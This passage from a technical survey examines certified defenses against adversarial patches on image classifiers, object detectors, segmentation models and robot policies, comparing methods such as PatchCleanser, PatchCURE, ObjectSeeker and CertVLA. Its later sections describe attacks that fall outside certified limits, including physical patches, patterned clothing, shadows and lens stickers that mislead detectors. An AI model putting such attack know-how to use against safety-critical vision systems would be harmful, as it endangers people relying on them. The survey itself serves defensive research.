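*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* explains that ViP and PatchCensor certify exactly the same images as one-mask agreement when they use the same classifier and masks. The gap between PatchCensor's reported 67.2% on ImageNet and ViP's 74.6% therefore comes from the network and its training, not from the alert rule. Certified accuracy depends mostly on how much of the image the masks have to hide and how well the classifier performs on the masked images.

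### When a mask hides the digits

PatchCleanser, which recovers the label with two rounds of masks, can certify very few images even when the network inside it is accurate on clean ones. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* tested it on 2,000 German traffic signs with two normally trained networks, a small one and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Without masks, the networks labelled 97.9% and 99.2% of the clean signs correctly, but PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of the signs with the small network and 4.8% with the ResNet-50.

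Certification failures come from the central masks, which hide the digits. The small network's error rate stayed at about 3% with a mask at the border, but an image loses its certificate if even one central mask causes the network to misclassify it.

The study's remedy is to train the network on signs partly covered by the defense's own masks. Every training sign has two of the 36 masks over it. One is drawn at random from the full set. The other is drawn from the 16 central masks half the time and from the full set otherwise, so it is central about 72% of the time. The proof still holds because it doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained.

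| Network and training | Clean accuracy, defended | Certified accuracy | Under attack, undefended | Under attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, masked | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masked | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With normal training, the defense did slightly more harm than good under attack. The last two columns are weak evidence, though, because the study used purely digital patches, each optimized against the undefended network at one random position. An attacker who targeted the defense could do more damage. Testing on 2,000 of the 12,630 available signs adds an uncertainty of only about two percentage points, but the study trained each network only once per method, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

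The study doesn't report how many of the 651 speed-limit signs had a certificate after retraining, so it is also unclear how much the training helped with them. The other 1,349 signs would be enough to reach 60% on their own. Central masks caused far fewer errors after retraining, so some speed-limit signs probably gained certificates.

### Training on the worst masks

Saha, Yu and colleagues had already tried to choose training masks more carefully in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023). PatchCleanser's default training uses Cutout, which hides two randomly placed 128-by-128-pixel squares in each image. Saha's group noticed that networks trained this way still misclassified some masked images in which much of the object was visible.

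Their method, Greedy Cutout, searches for the pair of masks that currently gives the network the highest loss and trains on that pair. Trying all 666 combinations for every training image would take too long, so it first tries each of the 36 masks alone and keeps the one with the highest loss. It then adds each of the other 35 in turn and keeps the worst pair, which takes 71 runs in total. A faster version tries nine large masks in each round, then only the four small masks that together cover the worst large one, which takes 26 runs over both rounds.

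On ImageNet, with a vision transformer and a 3% patch, the faster version raised certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.0%. With a 1% patch it gained only 0.4 points, presumably because the masks are smaller and Cutout already prepares the network for them.

Saha and colleagues also trained on random pairs of the defense's own masks, much as the later traffic-sign study did, but without favouring the centre. On ImageNet this did no better than Cutout, with 58.3% for the transformer and 50.3% against Cutout's 50.9% for a ResNet. The gain on traffic signs exceeded 50 points partly because the study compared its method with a network trained without masks. Cutout can produce a similar gain. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, PatchCleanser certified 0.9% of the images with a normally trained ResNet and 65.3% with one trained on Cutout.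 The traffic-sign study had no Cutout baseline, so it doesn't show how much the choice of masks contributed.

### More masks or larger ones

A defender can also make the classifier's task easier by using more, smaller masks. Saha's group compared 36 masks of 69 by 69 pixels with nine masks of 100 by 100. With nine masks, certifying an image takes 45 predictions instead of 666, but the transformer's certified accuracy for a 3% patch falls from 62.3% to 57.7%. Adding masks beyond 36 helps less and less, because a mask can never be smaller than the patch. Most of the 666 predictions are needed only during testing, since in use PatchCleanser usually stops after 36 on a clean image.

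Lyu and colleagues designed CertMask to certify more images at a lower cost. Their theory starts from the fact that a mask M pixels wide covers a patch p pixels wide only if the patch's centre lies within an interval of length M − p. From this they derive a minimum number of masks for covering every patch position at least k times in an image L pixels wide and high:

N ≥ k · ⌈ L² / (M − p)² ⌉

For a 224-pixel image, 64-pixel masks, a 32-pixel patch and k = 1, CertMask's theorem gives a minimum of 49 masks. But PatchCleanser covers every position with 36 masks of the same size, so the theorem is false as stated. The proof allows the patch's centre to be anywhere up to the edge of the image, where half the patch would be outside, although CertMask's threat model requires the whole patch to be inside. The error doesn't weaken security, because it only adds unnecessary masks, but it undermines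 the claim that the coverage is optimal.

Lyu and colleagues also present their coverage condition as sufficient for certification, which it isn't, because of the flaw in their voting rule.

CertMask's own results also cast doubt on the value of covering each position six times. One version uses every mask six times, which produces six copies of each prediction. For a 3% patch, it reached 78.6% certified accuracy and 82.0% clean accuracy, the same as using each mask once. Shifting the masks so that six different ones cover each position raised clean accuracy to 84.5% but lowered certified accuracy to 74.0%.

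The saving in computation is doubtful too. For a 2% patch, CertMask uses 48-pixel masks, and the formula for the shifted version gives

⌈3 · 224 / 16⌉ × ⌈2 · 224 / 16⌉ = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks

The program needs a prediction for every mask, even on a clean image. PatchCleanser tries at most 666 single masks and pairs of masks. The computation in the method from Lyu's group grows only in proportion to the number of masks, as they say, but the method needs far more masks, and they report no running times.

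### Buying speed with a smaller field of view

PatchCURE, by Xiang and colleagues, saves computation by splitting the network in two. The first part runs once per image to extract features. PatchCURE then applies each mask to those features and reruns only the second part. This is safe only if a patch can't influence too many features, so in the first part, the tiles of a vision transformer exchange information only within small groups. The second part can combine information from the whole image.

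The defender chooses the size of the groups and the layer at which to split the network. The table gives results on ImageNet for a 2% patch, measured on one workstation graphics card. The transformer has 12 layers, and "after layer 0" means the program masks the input before the first layer.

| Groups in the first part | Split after layer | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
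|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | – | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| Bands 32 pixels wide | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| Bands 32 pixels wide | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| Bands 32 pixels wide | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| Bands 16 pixels wide | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| Squares 32 pixels wide | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| Squares 32 pixels wide | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

Moving the split from the last layer to the input makes the system with wide bands almost ten times slower and adds only 3.6 percentage points of certified accuracy. The shape of the groups matters more. The wide bands run the full height of the image, and a 32-pixel patch can touch two of them, so each mask has to hide 29% of the image. With square groups, a mask needs to hide only 8%. But there are 36 masks instead of six, and a network that has to work within the small squares up to its last layer is a much weaker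 classifier.

The fastest setting is nearly as fast as the undefended network because only the final step, which takes little compute, runs for each mask. It certifies more images than PatchGuard or BagCert, the older fast defenses. PatchCleanser, retrained for this comparison, certified 61.1% but processed only 2.1 images per second.

Speeding up detection reduces accuracy less than speeding up recovery does. When Xiang's group replaced the recovery step with a Minority Reports-style check, the fastest setting certified 64.7% of images at 197 images per second, 20 points more than the same setting certified for recovery. ViP certified 74.6%, but at 2.5 images per second. A system that has to check every video frame may be better off with the faster method despite its lower certified rate, provided it can handle the alerts.

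### As the patch grows

Certified accuracy always refers to a maximum patch size, and it falls quickly as that size increases. The table shows PatchCleanser's results on ImageNet with a vision transformer and 36 masks. The middle column, calculated from the mask formula, gives the most of the image that a pair of masks can hide.

| Largest patch allowed, share of image | Hidden by two masks, at most | Certified accuracy |
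|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 16% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 19% | 59.0% |
| 8% | 32% | 46.1% |
| 25% | 65% | 20.5% |

Clean accuracy stays above 80% even in the last row, so a defender who looks only at clean accuracy won't notice that most of the certificates have been lost. The masks depend only on the patch size the defender prepares for, so preparing for an 8% patch when the attacker has only a 2% patch lowers certified accuracy by 16 points. But a defender who prepares for 2% has no guarantee against an 8% patch.

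The fastest PatchCURE setting is the most sensitive to larger patches because its bands already require masks that hide so much. With square groups and the split after the last layer, adding a second 32-pixel patch also lowered PatchCURE's certified accuracy, from 46.8% to 34.9%.

Lyu's group report a much flatter curve for CertMask, with about 66.8% of images certified when the patch is 130 pixels wide and covers a third of the image. This conflicts with another of their results, in which the same network certified only 62% with 120-pixel masks. Masks that cover a 130-pixel patch must be wider than 120 pixels, so they should certify fewer images.

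### What training cannot change

If part of a sign's number is visible under every pair of masks, a network can in principle learn to read it, so better training may make the image certifiable. In other cases the masks hide too much. In the traffic-sign study the patch covers 2.4% of the picture, but two masks can hide 16%, so they may cover a number that no allowed patch could cover completely. Using more, smaller masks would help in those cases but would require more computation.

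No amount of training or computation helps when a patch can replace the only evidence of the correct class. Suppose two photographs, one of a 30 km/h sign and one of an 80 km/h sign, differ only in the first digit, and a patch can cover that digit. An attacker who sticks a printed 8 over the 3 can produce exactly the photograph of the 80 sign. A detector that accepts the genuine 80 sign must also accept the altered 30 sign, because the pixels are the same, so it can't guarantee an alert for this attack.

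Recovery reaches its limit sooner than detection, as with the codes 11 and 22. If the two photographs differ in two places, each small enough for one patch to cover, an attacker can produce the same mixed image from either photograph. A detector can still raise an alert, but no method can always return the right label.

A classifier can appear to exceed this limit by guessing. If it outputs "50" whenever the digits are hidden, PatchCleanser may certify many of the 50 signs, but it will certify none of the 30 or 80 signs whose digits the masks can hide. Training on masked images can encourage such guesses, since the most common label is the best guess when no evidence is visible. An average over all classes doesn't show how much certification differs between them. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified every test image of a hamster but only 4% of those of the Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed that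 closely resembles related breeds.

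## Guarantees for object detection, segmentation and multi-label tasks

The proofs so far concern systems that give each image a single label. Many applications need more than that. An object detector returns a list of boxes, a segmentation model labels every pixel, and a multi-label classifier lists every object class in the image.

One-mask agreement is unreliable for object detection, segmentation and multi-label tasks. In a street scene with a car, a pedestrian and a distant cyclist, a mask large enough to cover a patch may also cover the cyclist, and the detector is right to leave the cyclist out. The other two boxes will probably shift by a few pixels from mask to mask. A rule that required identical outputs would therefore raise an alert on almost every clean image. In segmentation, the model also has to label the pixels hidden by the mask. A multi-label classifier with 80 classes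 has 2⁸⁰ possible answers, and a change in any one class makes two answers disagree.

Designers therefore prove guarantees for one object, pixel or class at a time, and they have to specify which errors each guarantee rules out. A hiding attack makes the model miss something that is there, as the cardboard patch of Thys and colleagues did with people. An inventing attack makes it report something that isn't there, such as a stop sign on an empty road. A guarantee against one kind of attack doesn't imply a guarantee against the other.

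### An alert for a missing object

In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) proved the first guarantee against hiding attacks. Their system runs an ordinary object detector alongside a second network, which produces an objectness map marking where the image seems to contain an object of any kind. The system erases the marks inside every box the detector returns. If the remaining marks form a large enough cluster, it raises an alert, because the detector has apparently missed an object.

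The second network is BagNet-33, whose small receptive fields limit how many features a patch can affect. The program sets negative scores to zero before adding them up, so a patch meant to hide an object can at most reduce the scores it affects to zero. For each patch position, the certification program sets those scores to zero and checks whether a cluster remains inside the object's true box. If one remains for every position, and the system finds the object in the clean image, the theorem guarantees that under any attack the system either returns a box over part of the object or raises an alert.

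BagNet misses many objects, but this doesn't cause false alerts, because the system accepts the ordinary detector's output when only the detector finds something. However, an object that BagNet misses can't be certified. Using the detector YOLOv4 and a 32 by 32 pixel patch in a 416 by 416 pixel image, Xiang and Mittal measured false alerts on 4.0% of images from VOC, a photograph dataset with 20 object classes. They certified 7.5% of the objects against a patch on the object itself, with a higher share for large objects.

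The guarantee doesn't cover the label or the size of the box. An attacker who gets the detector to draw one box around the whole image would erase every mark on the map and so trigger no alert. The theorem would still hold, because the box covers part of every object.

### Masking everything on one side of a line

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the alert and used an ordinary detector throughout. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and runs the detector twice for each line, masking a different side each time, for a total of 120 masked images. If a line misses the patch, one of its two masks covers the patch completely. The masks don't depend on the patch's size or shape, so the defender needs to estimate these only to calculate the certificates.

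The same object may now appear in dozens of masked images, so the program has to remove duplicate boxes. It drops a box found in a masked image if more than 60% of it lies inside a box of the same class from the unmasked image. It then groups the remaining boxes that overlap heavily and merges each group into one large box.

An attacker could try to abuse this step by creating a box that causes the program to drop a correct one. The proof limits the damage. Let b be the object's true box and m a box of the right class that the detector finds when a mask covers the patch. The object is certified if, for every allowed patch position, there is such a mask and such a box with

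(0.6·|m| − |m \ b|) / |b| > T

where |m| is the area of m, and m \ b is the part of m outside b. The theorem then guarantees that the final output contains a box of the right class covering more than a share T of the object.

Suppose the object has an area of 100, and the detector finds a box of area 50 around its visible half, with 5 of the 50 outside the object. The program drops this box only if another box covers more than 30 of its 50 units. At most 5 of those units lie outside the object, so more than 25 units of the object remain covered, and the formula gives (30 − 5)/100 = 0.25. If the program keeps the box, 45 units remain covered. Merging can only make boxes larger, so it doesn't reduce the coverage in either case.

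The main results use T = 0, so a box that covers any part of the object counts, even a box around the whole image. Xiang and colleagues point out that a defense could replace every alert with boxes of every class covering the entire image and still meet this standard. Returning boxes instead of alerts therefore adds much less here than recovering a label does in classification. They also tested a stricter standard that requires the overlap to exceed half of the area that the two boxes cover together. They could prove this only for distant patches, where it held for 48.3% of VOC objects with the detector YOLOR.

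### Patches on, near and far from the object

Because a patch can hide an object from a distance, Xiang and colleagues certified each object separately against three groups of patch positions. A patch is "on" the object if any of its pixels fall inside the object's box, "far" if it is more than a tenth of the image away, and "near" otherwise. The table gives the share of objects certified against a square patch covering 1% of the image, with YOLOR as the detector. Xiang and colleagues set YOLOR's confidence threshold so that it found 80% of the objects in clean VOC images and 60% in clean COCO images.

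| Defense | VOC, far | VOC, near | VOC, on | COCO, far | COCO, near | COCO, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, any label | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| ObjectSeeker, right label | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

The DetectorGuard figures for VOC are higher than in its original test, which used a different detector and different definitions of near and far.

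ObjectSeeker's lines are about 3% of the image apart, so at least one always fits between an object and a far patch. Masking along that line leaves the whole object visible and removes only some of the background. If the patch is near the object, there may be no line between them, and the mask then has to cut into the object. If the patch is on the object, the detector has to recognize the object from the part left on one side of the patch. Sometimes nothing is left, because 47.2% of COCO objects are smaller than the patch.

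An attacker who can put the patch anywhere will choose the worst position, and Xiang and colleagues found that the rate for all positions together equals the rate for patches on the object. For VOC, the rate against an unrestricted attacker is therefore 18.0%. The 58.9% rate applies only if something keeps the patch away from the object, for example when the attacker puts up a poster near a pedestrian who isn't cooperating.

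ObjectSeeker's higher rates require much more computation. DetectorGuard roughly doubles the running time on one graphics card, while ObjectSeeker needs 120 extra runs of the detector. With eight cards and other optimizations, ObjectSeeker can process 25 images per second.

### Neither defense rules out invented objects

If a patch makes the ordinary detector report a pedestrian on an empty road, DetectorGuard finds no objectness there but still accepts the false box. Xiang and Mittal suggest checking each box with a second, robust classifier, but they call this only an empirical defense.

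ObjectSeeker may even make it easier for an attacker to create false objects. It keeps every box from the unmasked image and adds boxes from the masked ones, so a false object that appears in only one of 121 runs can reach the output. ObjectSeeker requires high confidence for boxes from masked images, which limits ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can optimize a patch to produce a false box with high confidence.

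### A label for every pixel

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces Demasked Smoothing, which masks part of the image, uses an inpainting network to guess the hidden pixels, and runs an ordinary segmentation model on the result. The inpainting network receives only the pixels outside the mask, as the proof requires.

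To detect patches in segmentation, the method applies one-mask agreement to each pixel separately. The masks are full-height columns at least as wide as the patch, placed so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. Let f(x) be the segmentation of the unmasked image x, and let v(x) equal 1 at each pixel where the segmentations of all the masked versions agree with f(x), and 0 elsewhere. A 0 raises an alert for that pixel. The theorem guarantees that if v(x) = 1 at a pixel of the clean image x, then for every patched version x', either v(x') = 0 at that pixel or f(x') gives it the same label as f(x).

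Recovery uses a different set of masks. The program divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and creates five masked images, each showing only every fifth column, so that each column is visible in exactly one image. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns and therefore influence at most two of the five segmentations. If all five agree on a pixel's label in the clean image, at least three still give that label after an attack, and a majority vote returns the same label.

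The table shows results on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with 150 classes. Mean overlap is the overlap between predicted and true regions on clean images, averaged over the classes. It was 53.1 for the undefended model.

| Guarantee | Patch size | Mean overlap | Pixels certified and correct | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1% | 53.1 | 63.6% | 20.0% of correct pixels |
| Recovery | 0.5% | 24.9 | 46.2% | none |

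Recovery halves the quality of the segmentation because the inpainting network has to fill in four fifths of every image. Detection leaves the segmentation unchanged, but it raises alerts on a fifth of the correctly classified pixels. Almost every clean image therefore probably contains alerts, so an operator can't treat a single alerted pixel as a sign of an attack. The alert map is more useful for showing which parts of the segmentation to rely on.

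The average over pixels also gives more weight to large regions such as sky and road. When Yatsura and colleagues weighted every class equally, the guaranteed share of correctly found pixels was 32.6% for detection, compared with 64.5% without an attack. A column that hides a tenth of the image's width can cover a distant pedestrian entirely, leaving the inpainting network no information from which to restore them.

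An attack can't change the label of a certified pixel without triggering an alert, so the guarantee there covers both hiding a real pedestrian and inventing a false one. An attacker may be able to give the uncertified pixels any label, so Yatsura and colleagues report no useful limit on how much of an image an attack could falsely label as pedestrian.

### One yes-or-no question per class

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) covers both kinds of attack. It treats multi-label classification as a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, such as "dog" or "bicycle", and applies PatchCleanser's double masking to each decision. Running the classifier once on a masked image gives predictions for every class, so the extra classes add little computation.

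If a class is certified, no allowed patch can change its answer from the correct one. For every patched version of an image, this gives three bounds:

- The classifier correctly reports at least as many classes as are present and certified.
- It misses at most as many classes as are present but not certified.
- It invents at most as many classes as are absent and not certified.

Jacob and colleagues tested this on COCO with a vision transformer, 36 masks and a 2% patch. Average precision on clean images fell from 91.1 to 85.3, and guaranteed average precision under attack was 41.8. At a setting that guarantees finding half of the classes present, guaranteed precision was 51%, so in the worst case nearly half of the reported classes could be absent from the image.

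The large number of absent classes makes this bound hard to improve. If each image contains three of the 80 classes and only 2% of the other 77 lack a certificate, an attacker could still make the model report about 1.5 absent classes per image on average.

The classifier also doesn't count or locate objects. If a picture contains two people and a patch hides one, the label "person" is still correct. That may be good enough for sorting photographs, but not for driving a car, which has to avoid both people.

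### One object or the whole scene

Jacob and colleagues give an example of a picture with a dog, a bicycle and some people. Suppose a patch in the bottom left corner could hide the dog and the bicycle, while only a patch near the top could hide the people. None of the three classes is certified, because each has a position where an attack might succeed. But a single patch can't be in both places, so the classifier always finds at least one of the three.

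A guarantee about an object means that the system will find that particular object, such as a bicycle, whatever the patch. A guarantee about the scene is weaker, because the system only has to find at least one of a given set of classes, and which one it finds may depend on the patch. Jacob and colleagues used the scene-level argument to raise the guaranteed average precision on COCO from 41.8 to 44.9 without changing the classifier. This improves the guarantee for the scene but doesn't help a car that needs to detect the bicycle.

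A guarantee that the system finds every object in a scene is much stronger, because each object needs its own certificate. If 18% of objects are certified and the certificates are independent, all three objects would be certified in only 0.6% of three-object scenes. The certificates probably aren't independent, since large objects are easier to certify and some scenes contain only large ones, but the share of fully protected scenes is still hard to infer from the share of certified objects.

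### Robot policies

Robot policies pose a further problem because each action changes what the camera sees next. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that an attacker who sees only the start of a robot's run can make a fixed patch that disrupts the rest of the run.

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, describe certified robustness for these models as "largely unexplored" and propose a guarantee based on double masking. Actions are continuous, so they replace exact agreement with a tolerance. Let A_i be the action the policy chooses under mask i, and A_ij the action when mask j is added. The system executes A_i and certifies it if, for every j,

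d(A_ij, A_i) ≤ τ·(Q_ij + ε)

where d measures the difference between two actions, Q_ij is a high but normal value of that difference in clean runs, and ε is a tiny constant. One of the added masks covers the patch. The theorem therefore guarantees that a certified action is within the tolerance of one the policy would choose with the patch hidden. If the system certifies every action, the guarantee covers the whole run, even if the patch moves.

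The tolerance τ depends on how many clean runs the operator is willing to leave uncertified. Lu and colleagues set τ so that up to half of the clean runs could go uncertified. Lowering that limit would require a larger τ, which would allow the patch to change the actions more.

Keeping the robot's actions within the tolerance doesn't guarantee that it completes its task. To guarantee that, Lu and colleagues also assume that every run whose actions stay within the tolerance succeeds. In simulation, the OpenVLA-OFT policy completed 94% of its tasks under patch attacks, and every action in those runs was certified. The system decides during each run whether to issue a certificate, and a different attack could cause it to issue fewer, so the 94% is not a lower bound like certified accuracy.

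On a real robot, the policy π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch, four with a patch, and six with a patch and the defense. Only three of those six were fully certified. The defense is also slow. With 64 masks, one of the settings tested, it needs at least 66 runs of the policy for each decision, and over 4,000 if no mask passes until the end.

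## Attacks that fall outside the certified limits

Every certificate described so far assumes that the attacker uses a stated number of patches (usually one), keeps each within a stated size, and changes nothing outside them. The proof doesn't establish these assumptions, so the defender has to judge whether they hold on a real street, where stickers are measured in centimetres rather than pixels and an attacker may not use a sticker at all.

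### From centimetres to pixels

A flat object W metres wide, facing a camera Z metres away, spans

w = f · W / Z

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. With f = 1,000, a 40 cm patch spans 40 pixels at 10 m and 80 pixels at 5 m, so its area in the image quadruples when the distance halves. If the masks cover patches of up to 64 pixels, the guarantee applies only while the patch is at least 6.25 m away. Printing the pattern twice as wide pushes that limit out to 12.5 m.

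A patch's angle and shape can also put it outside the certified limits. A square sticker rotated by 45 degrees fits only inside an upright square with at least twice its area. Defending against long strips as well as squares reduces the number of images that can be certified. On 500 ImageNet photographs, Xiang and colleagues certified recovery for 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, but only 49.8% against any rectangle of that area.

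Cropping the image around the object removes the effect of distance. If a 60 cm traffic sign always fills the cropped picture, a 9 cm sticker on it always covers about 2.3% of that picture. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* sets its 2.4% limit on sign pictures rescaled to a fixed size. That limit would correspond to a sticker just over 9 cm wide on such a sign.

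But another vision model usually finds the sign before it is cropped, and the patch can influence that model too. If the patch moves the crop by a few pixels, almost every pixel in the classifier's input changes, including those far from the patch. The masked picture no longer matches the masked clean picture, so the proof fails at its second step. The cropping step would need its own guarantee. ObjectSeeker's main guarantee for object detectors is far too loose for this because it accepts a box around any part of the object.

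The camera can also spread a patch's effect to pixels outside the patch. A bright patch may make automatic exposure darken the whole picture, and image compression mixes the colours of neighbouring pixels. A defender can widen the masks slightly to allow for compression, but this doesn't work for a change in exposure.

### The sizes that attacks use

The 2% limit is a convention for comparing defenses, and many attacks exceed it. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) measures how much area an attack needs. Its attack, PatchBandit, uses only the scores that an object detector returns. It starts with a small patch, searches for a good position, adjusts the pixels by trial and error, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. An attack succeeds if it lowers the score of the detector's most confident class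 by at least 0.25 and to 0.10 or less.

| Object detector | Success rate | Median patch area | Success with a fixed 3.7% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% | 48.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 66.2% |
| YOLOS, a transformer | 59.1% | 8.3% | 36.0% |

On YOLOv5 and YOLOS, the typical patch was four times the customary limit. On Faster R-CNN, most patches were within the limit, but a certified defense might still not have stopped them, because many objects have no certificate even against small patches. The reported drop in confidence on Faster R-CNN is also only 0.075, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate near 90% when every success requires a drop of at least 0.25.

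These tests were digital, but the group also printed a patch, put it on bottles and took four photographs from about half a metre away. YOLOv5 classified the bottle as a chair in one and a TV monitor in another. In the other two, it detected a bottle but drew the box in the wrong place.

Patches that people wear also tend to work best at close range, where they take up the most pixels. *MVPatch* (2023) reports a success rate of 71.7% at 1 m, which falls as the person moves away. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* found its patches most effective between 1 and 1.5 m. With the camera from the example above and an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, a patch 24 cm wide would cover 6.3% of the image at 1 m and 2.8% at 1.5 m, so a 2% guarantee would not apply at those distances.

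A larger patch can also work from farther to the side of the object it hides. In the physical tests of *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), a patch had to be within a certain radius of an object to hide it, and that radius depended partly on the patch's size.

### More than one patch

A second sticker costs an attacker almost nothing. For the defender, the number of masked images grows quickly. Detecting K patches takes every set of up to K masks, and certifying recovery takes every set of up to 2K. With 36 masks, this gives:

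| Patches | Masked images for detection | Masked images for certifying recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 666 |
| 2 | 666 | 66,711 |
| 3 | 7,806 | 2,391,495 |

The reported speed for one-mask agreement is 0.16 seconds for 36 masked images. At that rate, checking one picture for two patches would take about 3 seconds, and checking it for three would take about 35. Faster hardware would shorten these times but would not reduce how much of the image the masks hide. If each patch may cover 2% of the image, the six masks needed to recover from three patches can hide 49% of it.

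Splitting a patch in two also makes certification harder, even when the total area stays the same. On their 500 ImageNet photographs, Xiang and colleagues certified 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the image, but 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. On ImageNette, an easier set with ten classes, the figures were 95.6% and 89.2%. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor the voting method they tested could certify any image against two larger patches, each 48 by 48 pixels and together covering 9% of the image.

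Treating two patches as one large patch works only if they are close together. *PatchGuard* points out that when patches are far apart, the region containing them all becomes too large to defend well, and the problem becomes more like defending against an attacker who can alter pixels anywhere.

In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) put patches at several places on a car and switched their patterns according to the camera's position, which misled YOLOv2 in up to 90% of video frames. Changing the pattern does not weaken a masking proof, because the proof already allows any patch content in every frame. But the attack falls outside the proof if more patches are visible in one frame than the defender has prepared for.

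### Clothing, shadows and stickers on the lens

Patterned clothing breaks the assumption about size. Zhang and colleagues describe two examples. AdvTexture repeats an adversarial pattern over a whole garment so that the attack works from every side, and AdvCaT makes the pattern look like ordinary camouflage. They also note that a detector trained on patches has more trouble locating a pattern that covers the whole object.

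If the person is far away, the garment may cover less than 2% of the image and so stay within the formal limit. The threat model then includes the attack, but the person is still very unlikely to be certified, because any mask that covers the garment also covers most of the person. The same applies to a texture that covers a whole car.

Shadows and projected light can break the assumptions that the altered area is limited in size and that its surroundings are unchanged. The proof still holds for a shadow that fits inside one of the masks, because it allows any change there. But a shadow can fall across most of a sign, and a beam of light can also brighten the wall behind it. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) tested four standard networks on German traffic signs with attacks prepared against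 a different network. ResNet-18 labelled 96.0% of the clean signs correctly, 75.8% of those with disturbing light, 61.4% of those with shadows and 50.4% of those with a printable patch. Accuracy followed the same order for the other three networks. An attacker who optimized the shadow for the network under attack could probably lower accuracy further.

A sticker on the camera lens changes the image without touching the scene. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) uses a translucent coloured strip, and the attacker chooses its position, colour, width and transparency. A sticker this close to the lens is out of focus, so its tint can spread over a large part of the picture. This breaks the assumption that everything outside a small region stays the same. The tint also appears in every frame until someone cleans the lens. MohajerAnsari and colleagues cite an earlier translucent lens sticker, by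 Zolfi and colleagues, that made a detector miss 42.3% of stop signs in physical tests.

### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure and may even do harm. They write mostly about faint changes to the whole image, but much of their argument also applies to patches.

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same for nearby inputs, not that the label is right, so an image that someone has already attacked can also receive one. For example, if a classifier gives every input the same label, its predictions are all perfectly stable, but most of them are wrong.

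A label that MRCert certifies can be wrong only if the system would have mislabelled the clean image anyway, or if the attacker's patch exceeded the certified limits.

The dispute therefore depends largely on whether attackers stay within the limits, and Cullen's group give a theorem about what happens when they don't. Suppose a certificate covers every change for which the square root of the summed squared pixel changes is at most r. An attacker who instead spreads the change evenly over all d colour values leaves the certified region once each value changes by more than

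r / √d

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and r = 1, the limit is about 0.0026 per value, which is less than one step on the usual 255-step scale. A certificate that appears to cover large changes under one measure can therefore cover almost none under another. Similarly, a guarantee against one patch covering 2% of the image does not extend to two patches of 1% each, even though they change no more pixels in total.

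Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can guide an attacker by revealing where attacks are impossible, and they advise restricting access to certificates. A masking proof still holds, because it already assumes that the attacker knows everything. But a published list of certified images would make it easier for a less informed attacker to find the uncertified ones, so the advice is sensible.

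Cullen's group also worry that operators may drop other protections if a supplier calls a model "guaranteed". *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), which proposes a certification method, contains a similar warning about a false sense of security. The worry seems plausible, but Cullen's group support it mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, not with evidence of how operators of certified models behave.

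The natural reply is that incomplete protection is still useful. A proof rules out a whole class of attacks, so anyone who still wants to attack the certified images has to use something that is larger, takes more effort or is easier to notice. Cullen and colleagues discuss this reply and partly accept its premise. They describe the certified size as a reliable proxy for both detectability and the effort an attack takes, except for geometric changes such as rotation.

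### Whether larger attacks are easier to notice

The evidence on visibility gives this reply little support. Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021), in *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, showed people images with patches covering less than 2% of the picture. Participants marked as altered 93.6% of the images with Brown's kind of patch, 37.0% of those with patches designed to blend in, and 12.2% of the untouched images. Size can't explain the difference between the two kinds of patch, because all the patches were small.

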